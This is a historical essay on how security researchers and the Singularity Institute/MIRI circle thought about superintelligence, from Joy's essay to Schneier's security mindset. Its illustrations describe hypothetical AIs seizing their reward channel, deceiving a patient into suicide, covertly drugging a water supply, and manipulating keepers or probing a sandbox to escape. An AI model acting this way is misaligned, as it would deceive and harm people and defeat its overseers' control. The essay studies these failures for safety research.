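# What computer security researchers said about machine superintelligence, 2000 to 2015

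## The two communities and the ideas they started from

A machine superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Two groups had reasons to think about one between about 2000 and 2015. Computer security researchers study how systems fail under deliberate attack, and a small number of them wrote or spoke about superintelligence, mostly in passing. Superintelligence was the main subject for a separate circle around the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. That circle did much of the early work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The two groups occasionally met and borrowed a few ideas, but more often they worked on similar problems without contact.

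### Security people around 2000

"The security community" is a loose name for people with different employers and different ideas of good work. Several kinds of them appear in the April 2000 issue of Crypto-Gram, the monthly newsletter of Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and chief technology officer of a security company. His 2008 essay on the "security mindset" later found readers in AI safety. Schneier (2000) opened the issue with the contest to choose a new American encryption standard, for which academic cryptographers had just met in New York to attack one another's ciphers. The cipher Rijndael scrambles a message in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, and the attackers got through 7, which was not enough to read a message. Schneier repeated a saying from the National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," and thought that even these partial attacks mattered.

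The same issue also covers hackers, who take products apart without permission. The L0pht, a hacker group, had released hacking tools for the Palm Pilot. Others had broken Cyber Patrol, a web filter for children, and its maker sued them. Practitioners in industry, including Schneier's company, sold defences. Systems researchers looked for flaws in whole designs. Avi Rubin and Dave Kormann found that Microsoft's Passport, a single login for many shops, could show users of one browser as logged out while leaving them logged in. Rubin announced this in the RISKS Digest (2000), a mailing list on computer failures that Peter Neumann moderated.

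Government specialists in high-assurance security built systems and produced strong evidence, often mathematical proof, that those systems met a security specification. A typical requirement was multilevel security, which meant that a computer holding both secret and unclassified files must never pass the secret ones to a person without the clearance. These specialists are harder to find in public, though the RISKS Digest for 6 February 2000 lists an item by Jeremy Epstein on a CIA director and multilevel security. The cypherpunks did nearly everything in the open. They wanted strong cryptography in private hands as a protection against governments, and they argued about it on a mailing list. A few of them, including Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, also had views on AI.

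What these people shared was mostly a vocabulary. In March 2000 a thief took a laptop with sensitive material on Northern Ireland from an MI5 agent at Paddington station in London. Encryption protected the data. Whether that was enough depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. A thief who means to sell the machine has no interest in the files. A hostile intelligence service does, and Steve Loughran pointed out in the RISKS Digest that the file encryption in Windows 2000 hid the contents of files but left their names readable, so a badly chosen name could give away that a secret plan existed. (Loughran thought it unlikely that MI5 used Windows 2000.)

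The *confinement problem*, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson named in 1973, is older. It is the problem of making sure that a program somebody else wrote does not leak the data you give it, such as the tax figures you want it to add up. Forbidding the program to write files or send messages is not enough. It can still keep the machine busy for a second to signal a one and leave it idle for a second to signal a zero, while an accomplice program measures how fast the machine runs and recovers your income bit by bit. A path like this, which leaks information through something not meant for communication, is called a *covert channel*.

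By 2000 the web had something much like a covert channel. A browser keeps the "last modified" date that comes with a page and sends it back on the next visit to check whether the page has changed. In the RISKS Digest of 30 March 2000, Martin Pool described how a server could give each visitor a different false date and recognise the visitor when it came back. There were enough possible dates to tag about a billion browsers. Pool presented this as a privacy problem and did not call it a covert channel.

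### The circle around the Singularity Institute

The other group started from an argument about speed. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". Good later called the result an *intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, describes it as a feedback loop in which a sufficiently smart AI rewrites itself, becomes smarter, and so gets better at rewriting itself.

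Simple arithmetic shows why this alarmed people and where the reasoning might fail. Suppose a machine needs one year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs six months to design the next one, which needs three, and the whole endless series (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) takes two years. That holds only if each redesign is no harder than the one before. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, every step takes a full year and the machine's speed doubles annually, which is fast but not an explosion. Much of the later disagreement about superintelligence is over which assumption is closer to the truth.

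The institute's name came from a related idea, the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. According to its tax filings, its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders meant to build such an AI themselves, and the stated mission shifted only later towards making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence, whoever built it, turned out well.

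*Friendly AI* was their name for an advanced AI whose goals are good for people. An AI that runs a hospital, for example, might have the goal of shortening the waiting list. It could treat patients sooner or remove their names from the list, and either would meet the goal as written. A Friendly AI would not consider removing names, because it would care about what happens to the patients, so nobody would have to foresee that trick and forbid it. This example has no attacker. A security researcher who asked for the threat model would get the odd answer that the danger is the system itself, working as designed. Yudkowsky also took some time to recognise this danger. Timelines dates his "awakening", when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to between 2000 and 2003.

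At first the circle talked on mailing lists. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", began on 6 February 2000, and the older Extropians list carried some of the same discussion. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky started a new site, LessWrong, with his posts from that blog. The institute reported that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first found it through LessWrong. They came to AI risk through an interest in clear thinking rather than through security problems such as broken login systems and stolen credit cards.

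### Bill Joy's essay and Ray Kurzweil's answer

On 12 March 2000, when SL4 was five weeks old, a member posted a newspaper story to it. In the story, *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau (2000) reported that Bill Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy was chief scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet". Others had said such things before, but few of them had Joy's standing among engineers, which was a large part of why his warning was news.

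*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) begins in a hotel bar in 1998, where the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil told Joy that people would soon merge with robots. Joy argued that by 2030 computers should be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot that could copy itself. Engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines at the scale of molecules) could copy themselves too, and Joy saw this as the common danger, since a bomb goes off once while "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large plants, but knowledge would be enough for these new technologies, which put them within reach of small groups. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up some lines of work altogether. He repeated the warning that May at a talk cosponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,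 where he said, "I won't work on nanotechnology" (Jackson, 2000, *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*).

Joy's argument relied mostly on self-replication and little on superintelligence. He gave only one sentence to the step from one intelligent robot to a whole species of them. He was almost relaxed about uncontrolled copying in computer networks, the subject closest to his own work, writing that it "can be a nuisance" and at worst takes down a machine or a network. Security readers would probably find a more modest argument of his stronger. He had struggled his entire career to make software reliable, had not managed it to his own satisfaction, and concluded that people "tend to overestimate our design abilities". That worry applies to an intelligent machine whether or not it copies itself.

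Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real but rejected giving up whole fields, because less responsible people would continue the work underground. His test case was the computer virus. People had first feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but he wrote that an "immune system" of defences had developed and been "largely effective", keeping the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), published in *Partisan Review*, repeated the claim and described the defences as keeping "pace with the dangers". To the objection that computer viruses do not kill anybody, Kurzweil answered that this helped his case. He argued that more people are tempted to write viruses that do not kill, and defenders grow lazy about them, whereas a lethal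 replicator would provoke a far more intense response.

The answer is clever, but it addresses only how hard the defenders try, not when they start. Klaus Brunnstein, who studied computer viruses at the University of Hamburg, had complained in the RISKS Digest that March that people ask for protection only after an attack has hurt them, and that software is insecure by nature. He was writing about a German ministry's website whose links led to pornography, not about Joy. If Brunnstein was right about the order of events, an immune system that learns from the first infection is adequate when the damage is lost files, but much less reassuring when it is a plague. Besides the immune system, Kurzweil wanted regulation and advance bans on some designs. The figure of a tenth of one percent is given without a source.

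When summing up Joy, Kurzweil also raises a question that matters more for superintelligence, whether robots more intelligent than people would stay "reliably friendly to mere humans", but he never returns to it. The virus comparison cannot settle this question, because viruses of that period did not study their opponents and change their plans.

The closest thing to a security design in the exchange came from Ralph Merkle, whom Kurzweil cites as a nanotechnologist. Merkle was also one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. In his "Broadcast Architecture", a replicator has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so switching off the server stops the copying. This looks sound against a laboratory accident, but it does nothing against someone who builds a replicator with the instructions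 inside, and Kurzweil expected such people to work underground.

### How security people replied

Neither man spoke as a security researcher. Joy called himself "more a computer architect than a scientist", and Kurzweil was known for a reading machine for the blind and for his forecasts. Replies from people who did work in security are few. The clearest is *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (Trei, 2000), an email that Peter Trei of the company RSA Security sent to the cypherpunks and cryptography lists on 15 March 2000. Trei urged readers to take the essay seriously, since Joy was no crank and had "reputation capital to burn". Most of what Trei added was political. He expected the essay to be "manna from heaven" for those who wanted tighter control over people, and thought they would cite it against privacy and anonymity. The journalist Declan McCullagh forwarded the message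 to his own wider list the same day. Trei did not discuss whether a machine smarter than people could be kept under control.

Hal Finney, who had worked on the encryption program PGP, was less impressed by Joy's article. On the Extropians list, Finney (2000) counted its acronym "GNR", for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, among "many things that annoyed me".

The RISKS Digest and Schneier's newsletter are obvious places to look for other reactions to Joy's essay. The RISKS issues of 24 and 30 March list no item on it, though they do list a cut cable that grounded Northwest Airlines, stolen credit card numbers and the software fault that probably doomed a Mars lander. Schneier's April newsletter does not list the essay among its topics or news items either. Three issues in four weeks are far too few to show that the profession ignored Joy, but the lack of a RISKS item is consistent with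 what its readers usually sent in, which was mostly reports of things that had already gone wrong.

### Before deep learning

Nearly everyone in this history pictured a different kind of AI from the one that arrived. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a large image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that are adjusted by training rather than written by a programmer. Image recognition changed quickly after that, but ideas about superintelligence changed more slowly, so "before deep learning" describes a way of thinking that lasted well past 2012.

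The Singularity Institute, for example, launched its own programming language, Flare, in July 2001 to help build its AI, and cancelled the project in 2003. People who expect to write a mind line by line will naturally ask what they can prove about the code. With a trained network, the first question is what the training has produced, but hardly anyone was asking that about superintelligence yet. One exception was Joy, who seems to have remarked at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000 that the machines of the day, including neural networks, had no values to guide them, if a listener's report in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) is accurate.

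### What survives

That "if" applies to much of the evidence. The listener, who had gone to hear Joy, Kurzweil, Merkle and others, labels one quotation a paraphrase and admits to remembering no specifics of what one speaker said. A webcast of the day also went online, according to Foresight's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*.

Email has survived best. Trei's message still has its timestamp and company address, and the archive of McCullagh's list holds a second copy. The SL4 messages are on Wei Dai's site. The RISKS Digest also has an index, in which Neumann summarized most items in one line each. Web pages have survived less well. The Wayback Machine's first copy of the institute's site dates from seven weeks after the founding, the oldest surviving post on the institute's blog is from July 2007, and some links in the online archive of Schneier's newsletter are marked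 as dead.

The surviving record favours people who liked to argue in public. Cypherpunks left thousands of messages, while government engineers left few and presumably wrote some things that were secret. A security engineer who thought superintelligence was nonsense had little reason to write that down, so the surviving remarks probably lean towards people who found the subject interesting. Almost none of the conversation survives. After the Stanford symposium, a crowd kept Joy in the hallway for most of an hour, but the listener who mentions this doesn't report what they asked him.

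## Talks at hacker conferences and posts on security blogs

Hackers gave a few talks about advanced AI between 2008 and 2015, and in most of them the speaker treated the machine as something to build or to become. The talks below come from InfoconDB, an online catalogue of hacker conferences, from the programme of the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, and from a German science library's video portal. This sample leaves out Black Hat and RSA, two large industry conferences, and would miss brief discussions of superintelligence in talks on other subjects. Most of the evidence is abstracts, which speakers write in advance to attract an audience, so it is a better guide to what they thought would interest hackers than to what they said in the talks.

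### Merging with machines

Ben Sgro (2008) gave a talk called *The Singularity: Focus on Robotics and Hackers* on 19 July 2008 at The Last HOPE, a hacker conference in New York. Sgro, who worked on evolutionary robotics, thought that robotics was where computing had been in the 1970s, complicated and with few practical uses. He expected that in less than forty years people would merge their bodies and minds with the technology they were then building. He also expected machines to "mimic humans, surpass them, and proceed to yield creations of their own". He brought robots to show and promised to discuss where hackers fit in.

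The remark about machines with creations of their own comes close to Good's intelligence explosion, which worried the Singularity Institute, but Sgro gave no sign of worry. Perhaps merging made control seem unnecessary, since a person who has become part of the machine need not fear it. But that holds only if people merge with machines before machines surpass them, and Sgro predicted both without saying which would come first.

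Richard Thieme, an author and professional speaker who addressed DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, over several decades, was more interested in the human body. At an Australian security conference in 2006, someone had asked him where hacking was headed. Thieme (2009) presented his answer in *Hacking, Biohacking, and the Future of Humanity*, at DEF CON 17 on 2 August 2009. He predicted that hackers would move on to human beings, and wrote that "the evolution of post-human identity is in our hands." He said a person could buy what they needed to alter a genome in a garage for a few thousand dollars, and he expected robotics and nanotechnology to change people too.

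Thieme's talk at DEF CON 20 on 28 July 2012, *Twenty Years Back, Twenty Years Ahead*, was mostly about hackers and institutions. He looked back to his keynote at DEF CON 4, which presented hacking as practice for "trans-planetary life". Mudge, formerly of the L0pht, had recently told him that some of the audience understood it and others "thought you were nuts". By 2012 Mudge worked for DARPA, and Thieme saw hackers disappearing into their employers, which he called "many Borgs, not one", after the *Star Trek* villains who absorb people into a collective. Neither the abstract for this talk nor the one from 2009 mentions AI.

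The abstract of *biotech and humanity 2.0*, which Thieme gave at DEF CON 23 in 2015, doesn't mention AI either. He treated the self as "a system open to modification and hacking". He had recently received artificial lenses in both eyes, and he described research on deleting and implanting memories and on new senses, such as feeling the earth's magnetic field. The same list includes clairvoyance and telepathy, for which there is no good evidence, so it is hard to know how much to trust the rest.

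Ten years later Thieme did turn to AI. In *Thinking Like a Hacker in the Age of AI*, a talk at DEF CON 33 on 9 August 2025, Thieme (2025) said that technology, and AI in particular, had created a "meta-system" that was "exceeding our control" and "thinking about us in its own unique terms". In 2009 he had described the future as being in hackers' hands, but he now saw it slipping out of everyone's control. His advice had changed much less. He still wanted people to think like hackers, critically and creatively, and to work together. He did not say in the talk's abstract what the meta-system might be trying to do.

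### Joscha Bach tells hackers to build a mind

The fullest discussion of danger came from an outsider, Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who had spent his career in AI. He spoke on 29 December 2013 in Hamburg at the 30th Chaos Communication Congress, a large German hacker meeting. In the programme entry for his talk, *How to Build a Mind*, Bach (2013) asked whether people would one day build AI at or beyond the human level, and answered "Very likely". He would not say when, "because the specs are not fully done yet".

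Bach told the audience, "You should all do AI. Maybe," because he thought AI was the best way to find out what a mind is. He argued that a programmer can test a theory of mind by writing it down in full and running it, while a philosopher has no way to test one. He compared neuroscientists who study neurons to somebody studying feathers under a microscope to learn how birds fly.

Then he raised what he called the "big ethical question", whether it would be dangerous to share the planet with something as smart as people or smarter. His answer took a few minutes of a 56-minute talk:

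- Intelligence on its own "is not a reason to get up in the morning". People strive for power because evolution gave them motives as well as brains.
- A designer could give an AI almost any motives. In practice they would probably come from the setting in which people built it.
- That setting would probably be a large organisation, such as a corporation or a government. The AI to expect was therefore "organisational AI", and not a small cleaning robot fighting its way out of slavery.
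- Organisations already have goals that are not human goals, and more power than any individual. Some of what they do is bad for human survival, so the big dangers of AI "are already there".

Bach concluded that AI did not really add a new danger, and that people should build it.

The Singularity Institute would have agreed with the first two steps, but saw them as a reason for alarm. If a machine can have any motives, somebody has to make sure that it gets good ones. The last step is the weak one. A corporation with bad goals still has to act through employees, who can refuse an order, talk to a newspaper or do the work badly. A corporation staffed by machines would lose that check, which looks like a new danger even if its goals stay the same.

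Bach's reassurance is also in some tension with his own design. He had told the audience that a hunger for power comes from motives and not from intelligence. Later in the talk he listed the demands that a motivational system should contain, from which the machine would form its goals. They included food, rest, the approval of others, the reduction of uncertainty, and gaining competence, which he explained as wanting "to become more powerful in many many dimensions". He had in mind things like learning a musical instrument, but this is still roughly the kind of motive he had said leads to a hunger for power. A machine might also seek power without any such motive. An AI with the job of winning contracts for a firm has a use for money and influence whether or not it enjoys having them.

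Bach may have been calm partly because he expected slow progress. The human genome fits in about 775 megabytes, less than Microsoft Windows, and only a small part of it describes the nervous system. Bach took this to mean that the problem was "not hopeless", but he saw hundreds of doctoral theses' worth of work ahead and expected many small steps instead of one big idea. He did not describe an intelligence explosion in the talk. He also thought the AI research of 2013 was in "kind of a sad state", because most of it went into applications such as robotics and statistical machine learning. He granted that this work was useful but thought it had little to do with understanding minds. Machine learning nevertheless produced the powerful AI systems of the following decade.

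Bach liked the Congress, where he found the audience "very smart and curious" and the format free of academic habits, and he kept coming back. In *Computational Meta-Psychology* (2015), at the 32nd Congress, he asked how meaning, emotion and love can subvert a mind that works by computation. He again focused more on how minds work than on what an artificial mind might do to people.

### AI against AI

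On 5 August 2015, Dan Mitchell, a data scientist at the security company ThreatConnect, gave a talk called *AI and CND* (computer network defence) at BSidesLV, a smaller conference held in Las Vegas in the same week as DEF CON (Mitchell, 2015). He had no degree but had spent sixteen years in the security industry, and a fascination with sentient machines had drawn him into the field. He called the talk "purely speculative, yet fun and imaginative" and introduced the idea of AIs competing as attacker and defender. This part was less speculative than he suggested, because DARPA was already running the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs of roughly this kind.

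The abstract describes the ordinary threat model of computer security, but with faster attackers and defenders. Each side has an AI, and the danger to the defender is that the attacker's is better. The abstract does not raise the possibility that the defender's own AI might have goals its owner does not share.

The talks in this sample seldom treat advanced AI as a system that might pursue the wrong goals. Bach is the only speaker who clearly raised that possibility before 2016, and he came from AI research, not security. Not all of the talks treat advanced AI as something that hackers will join, build or merge with. Mitchell's machines are weapons, and none of Thieme's three early abstracts mentions AI, so his talks are evidence about hackers' interest in changing themselves and only loosely about AI. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, as the written record does.

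### Fifty years of security without AI

Alan Cox, an engineer known for his long work on the Linux kernel, was due to give a keynote on the next fifty years of computer security in October 2005. Dumbill (2005) interviewed him about it that September in *The Next 50 Years of Computer Security*, and the interview does not mention AI. Cox's forecast gives some idea of what security people worried about when nobody had asked them about AI.

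Cox thought security was "rather basic and mostly reactive". A fast worm that also wiped the start-up code of the machines it reached could destroy half the PCs exposed to the internet within hours. The main protection was that "most attackers want to control and use systems" instead of destroying them. He had hopes for tools that check code for mistakes, programming languages that make some mistakes nearly impossible, and layers of defence that limit the damage when one layer fails. But nobody could verify or debug the user. Telling people not to install free screen savers does not work, so he wanted the system to refuse to install them, which would lead to a call to the helpdesk instead of a virus outbreak.

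Cox said that secure programs, reliable programs and correct programs "are all different things", and that knowing how to prove a program secure does not mean knowing how to make it correct. He was not thinking of superintelligence, but a proof that nobody can break into an AI would likewise not show that the AI does what its makers want.

Cox gave the keynote as planned. According to a summary posted by the Slashdot reader bariswheel, he again talked about modular design, trusted hardware and users who ignore dialog boxes. He said that understanding users was "the target for the next 50 years".

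Schneier (2005), in *Alan Cox on Security*, linked to the interview and added only that Cox "says a lot of the same things I've been saying". Readers brought up AI in the comments. One of them, pdf23ds, thought the forecast was hopelessly narrow, and expected AI that could hold a convincing conversation in limited settings within ten years and at near human level within twenty. The chatbots of 2025 roughly matched that prediction. pdf23ds also warned that a "maliciously–or incompetently–designed AI" could be as dangerous as grey goo, the imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything.

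The word "incompetently" is notable because it describes a catastrophe without an attacker, on a security blog in 2005. Nobody took up the warning. Nigel Sedgwick and Yvan Boily argued instead about how soon AI would come and by what route. Sedgwick expressed "a certain scepticism" and asked whether anyone had yet built a machine with the intellect of a bee, a salmon or a hamster. He argued that anyone who could simulate a human brain would be able to simulate a simpler one long before. Boily replied that a machine needs only to produce the right results and need not copy an animal on the way. Schneier called predictions that far ahead "a futile exercise".

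### Security bloggers on AI

Kemal Akman, known to hackers as Mixter, was the first security professional in the sample to write at length about the danger. His *Security and Complexity Issues Implicated in Strong Artificial Intelligence, an Introduction* was published on 25 February 2011 on the futurist site of the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with threats to human survival. According to the foundation's author page, Akman had written early demonstrations of distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many computers at once, and worked as a security architect. He was also a member of a German transhumanist association.

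Akman wrote that familiar attacks, such as worms and credit card theft, had followed "a narrow and predictable pattern" because the attackers all had to use the same kinds of computers, networks and gullible people. He thought a self-improving AI would soon replace the hardware and software, ending this pattern. An AI would need all the usual precautions, such as checking a program's inputs, restricting its access and handling its errors safely, but he thought these would not be enough, partly because it might persuade its keepers to remove its limits. He took from Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute the idea that the AI has to be friendly from the start, since people would control only its first version. He also adopted their interest in errors of human reasoning and gave designers a list of biases to watch for, but he did not show how a bias such as loss aversion would lead to a flaw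 in an AI.

His argument from complexity is not very strong, because plenty of unpredictable things are harmless. He pointed out that very simple rules can produce patterns nobody would predict, and that an AI would be far more complex than any such rule, but the patterns in his own illustration do no harm. His comparison with rockets is better, and more worrying than he made it. He wrote that engineers build rockets with great care and backup systems, and that many launches still fail, though the error rate keeps improving. It improves because engineers can try again after a failure, which people cannot do with an AI if they control only its first version.

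Posts on security companies' own blogs came later, after famous people had made the subject news. On 24 March 2015 the antivirus company Sophos ran *Will artificial intelligence keep humans as pets*, by Mark Stockley. He was responding to a warning from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and also quoted Elon Musk. Stockley mentioned that the approaching limit on how small transistors can get might stop AI, but then dismissed that kind of reply. He wrote that sometimes the downside is so severe that likelihood does not matter, "only that it's possible". Taken literally, this would justify alarm about almost anything. Security people do not usually work this way, because they have to choose which of many possible attacks to spend money defending against.

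Stockley's best argument is in the comments, where a reader had suggested Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which in his stories forbid robots to harm people. Stockley answered that a programmer could either spell out exactly what the laws mean, which would turn them into "Three Million Lines of Code" with all the bugs that implies, or leave the AI to interpret them, which would give no protection against a bad AI. He wrote that the laws are "what project managers think implementation looks like". This is close to the problem that Friendly AI was supposed to solve, and Stockley seems to have reached it from ordinary experience with software.

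Other readers were not persuaded. One called real AI "a pipe dream" that most people alive would never see. Another proposed pulling the plug, and Paul Ducklin of Sophos replied by quoting the computer's refusal of an order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A third thought that clever devices and people willing to use them would be enough to wipe out humanity, even without fully autonomous AI.

The clearest exception to this reading of the talks is *Artificial intelligence safety, or When to expect SkyNet?*, which the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky published on 12 June 2015. The unnamed blogger asked whether programmers could build a reliable "safety lock" for an AI, and noted that the harm need not be intentional. In an example taken from the novelist Stanisław Lem, a machine with no enemy and no fault in its code keeps a society in balance. It finds that the population is growing faster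 than anyone can provide for it. It learns of a harmless chemical that suppresses ovulation, decides to solve the problem by adding the chemical to the drinking water, and then has only to decide whether to tell anybody.

Kaspersky's blogger then treated the safety lock as a security problem. The lock would be a *sandbox*, a closed-off space in which a browser, for example, runs a stranger's program so that it cannot affect the rest of the computer. This resembles Lampson's confinement problem. The blogger admitted that no sandbox is perfect and cited Venom, a recent bug that had shown programs can get out. An AI would be well suited to testing its own sandbox for holes. Cutting it off from the world entirely would make it nearly useless, and it could still manipulate the people who talked to it. Even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, had gotten people to reveal personal information by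 asking polite questions.

Andrey Lavrentiev, who headed the company's technology research department, thought the lock would become impossible once machines could reason about what they perceived, because they would then find ways around any rule people had given them. The blogger nevertheless ended by saying that full AI might prove impossible, and that in the short term the damage would be to people such as taxi drivers.

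A year later, in June, the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2016), complained in *Artificial Intelligence* about how heavily new and "exceptionally-ambitious" security companies used the term "artificial intelligence" in their marketing.

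## How Schneier's "security mindset" reached AI safety researchers

Akman applied the Singularity Institute's ideas about AI to security. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, also borrowed ideas from security. One that lasted was Schneier's "security mindset", his name for the habit of asking how somebody could make a system fail.

### An essay about teaching engineers

Schneier (2008) opened *The Security Mindset* with a story about an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card from the box so that the company could mail some. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested in the company's willingness to send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

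SmartWater is a better example because it is a security product. Each owner gets a liquid with a unique identifier and paints it on valuables as proof of ownership. If the police find a painted television in a burglar's house, they can tell whose it is. Schneier thought a better idea would be to paint his liquid on someone else's valuables and then call the police. This trick would work even if the chemistry had no flaws, because the liquid shows only that somebody used a particular bottle on a particular object, and the scheme assumes that people paint only what they own.

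Schneier wrote the essay, which Wired ran as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, to draw attention to an undergraduate course in which Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington was trying to teach the mindset. Kohno had students post security reviews of everyday things, such as traffic lights, pill boxes and dorm rooms. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier suspected that cryptography, or even safecracking, was far easier to teach than this way of looking at the world. But he wanted designers to learn it, because the people who made voting machines and medical devices (he did not mention AI) were too busy getting them to work to notice how they might fail.

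Some of Schneier's readers objected to his contrast between security people and engineers. Fred P replied that good engineers think about failure too. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, probably had the best answer to this. He said that engineers ask about accidents, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security people ask about failures that somebody intelligent has arranged. He added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, since accidents can be far more common than attacks. Much of the later argument about AI is over which of these two kinds of failure a badly designed AI would produce.

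### The AI that only answers questions

MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* applied the essay to AI in 2013. It quoted the SmartWater passage and complained that writers on machine ethics kept asking how a solution would work when they should have asked how it would fail.

Its example was a proposal for an AI that would be safe because it did very little. The AI would be very good at prediction and would give people the written answers that it predicted would achieve their goals. Viliam Bur found a way for this to go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that there is no way, that the patient will die soon, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the AI has achieved the goal it was given.

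The machine considers many possible texts and predicts what the patient will do after reading each one, whether the disease will then be gone, and how much that will cost. A text that recommends a cheap drug might score well, but the drug costs something and may not work. The false death sentence gets a perfect score. The machine never checks whether a text is true, because it chooses texts for their effects, and this forecast comes true only because the patient believes it. Limiting the AI to text doesn't help, since the patient acts on what it writes. A rule that the patient must survive would block this answer, but the machine would then choose the text with the next-best score.

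MIRI wrote that the security mindset was one of the traits it looked for in researchers it might hire or work with. It wanted people who already had the habit, whereas Schneier had praised a course that might teach it to designers in general. MIRI also cautioned against being infinitely sceptical of results that might help, and said that people should think in probabilities. MIRI (2014), which was also interviewing security researchers that year, cited covert channels as a problem that people had studied successfully decades before anyone saw it in the wild.

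### From an attacker to a search

Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, covered the idea at greater length in *AI safety mindset*. The article uses the SmartWater example again but acknowledges that the comparison with security is imperfect, because security designers can assume there is an attacker, while an AI should not be an adversary at all if its makers have done their work properly. According to the article, the two fields share the difficulty of dealing with something that looks for options the designers did not think of.

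The main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI tries to maximise a number that arrives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that people would control the number and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the channel from its programmers and making sure they never got it back. This would not be a malfunction, since AIXI's only goal is to maximise reward.

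In a second case, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested at a Singularity Summit that an AI would do science and make art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it senses. Science helps with compression because a law of nature describes many observations in a few symbols. But a machine could do much better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Encrypted zeros look like noise, which is nearly impossible to compress, but once the machine has the key, they shrink to almost nothing.

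Arbital also has a loose comparison from logic for why this kind of work is hard. A bridge builder needs to show that

- there is a design *d* such that *d* stands up.

A security designer needs to show that

- there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that an opponent can find, *d* survives *a*.

The words "for every" make success harder to reach and also harder to recognise, since a hundred failed attacks do not rule out the next one. Setting a goal for an AI has the same form. Anyone who expects a goal to produce a certain result is claiming that every other result within the AI's reach would score lower, and Schmidhuber's claim failed because of the encrypted zeros. (A bridge also has to stand up in every wind, but engineers have a fairly good idea of what winds to expect.)

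Yudkowsky illustrated the point with numbers in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Suppose a program reads one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are 2^8000 possible inputs, which is more than 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has less than a 1 in 10^2300 chance of doing so, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent adversary who understands the program may still be able to find one.

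Amber takes this to mean that the trouble comes from having a clever opponent. Coral says this is almost right, but that "the optimization part" is what matters. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states that it would never reach by accident. A burglar is one such process, and an AI's search for the best answer is another. This is the main change AI safety researchers made to Schneier's idea. His attacker is a person outside the system who wants something its owner does not want to give. In the AI examples, the search is part of the system, and neither AIXI nor the medical adviser is hostile to people.

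### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky also divided the security mindset into two parts. *Ordinary paranoia* means imagining attacks and blocking them. *Deep security*, a name Amber suggests, means designing a system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions.

Coral gives the example of a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that somebody will read the file, so hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why Amber doesn't encrypt the key too, and hide seven keys in seven places. But the seven hiding places are not independent. An attacker who has found the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and then the other keys are no harder to get.

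The deeper solution is to store a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file has nothing that the login screen will accept. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, though protecting the disk is still sensible in case the hash function has a weakness.

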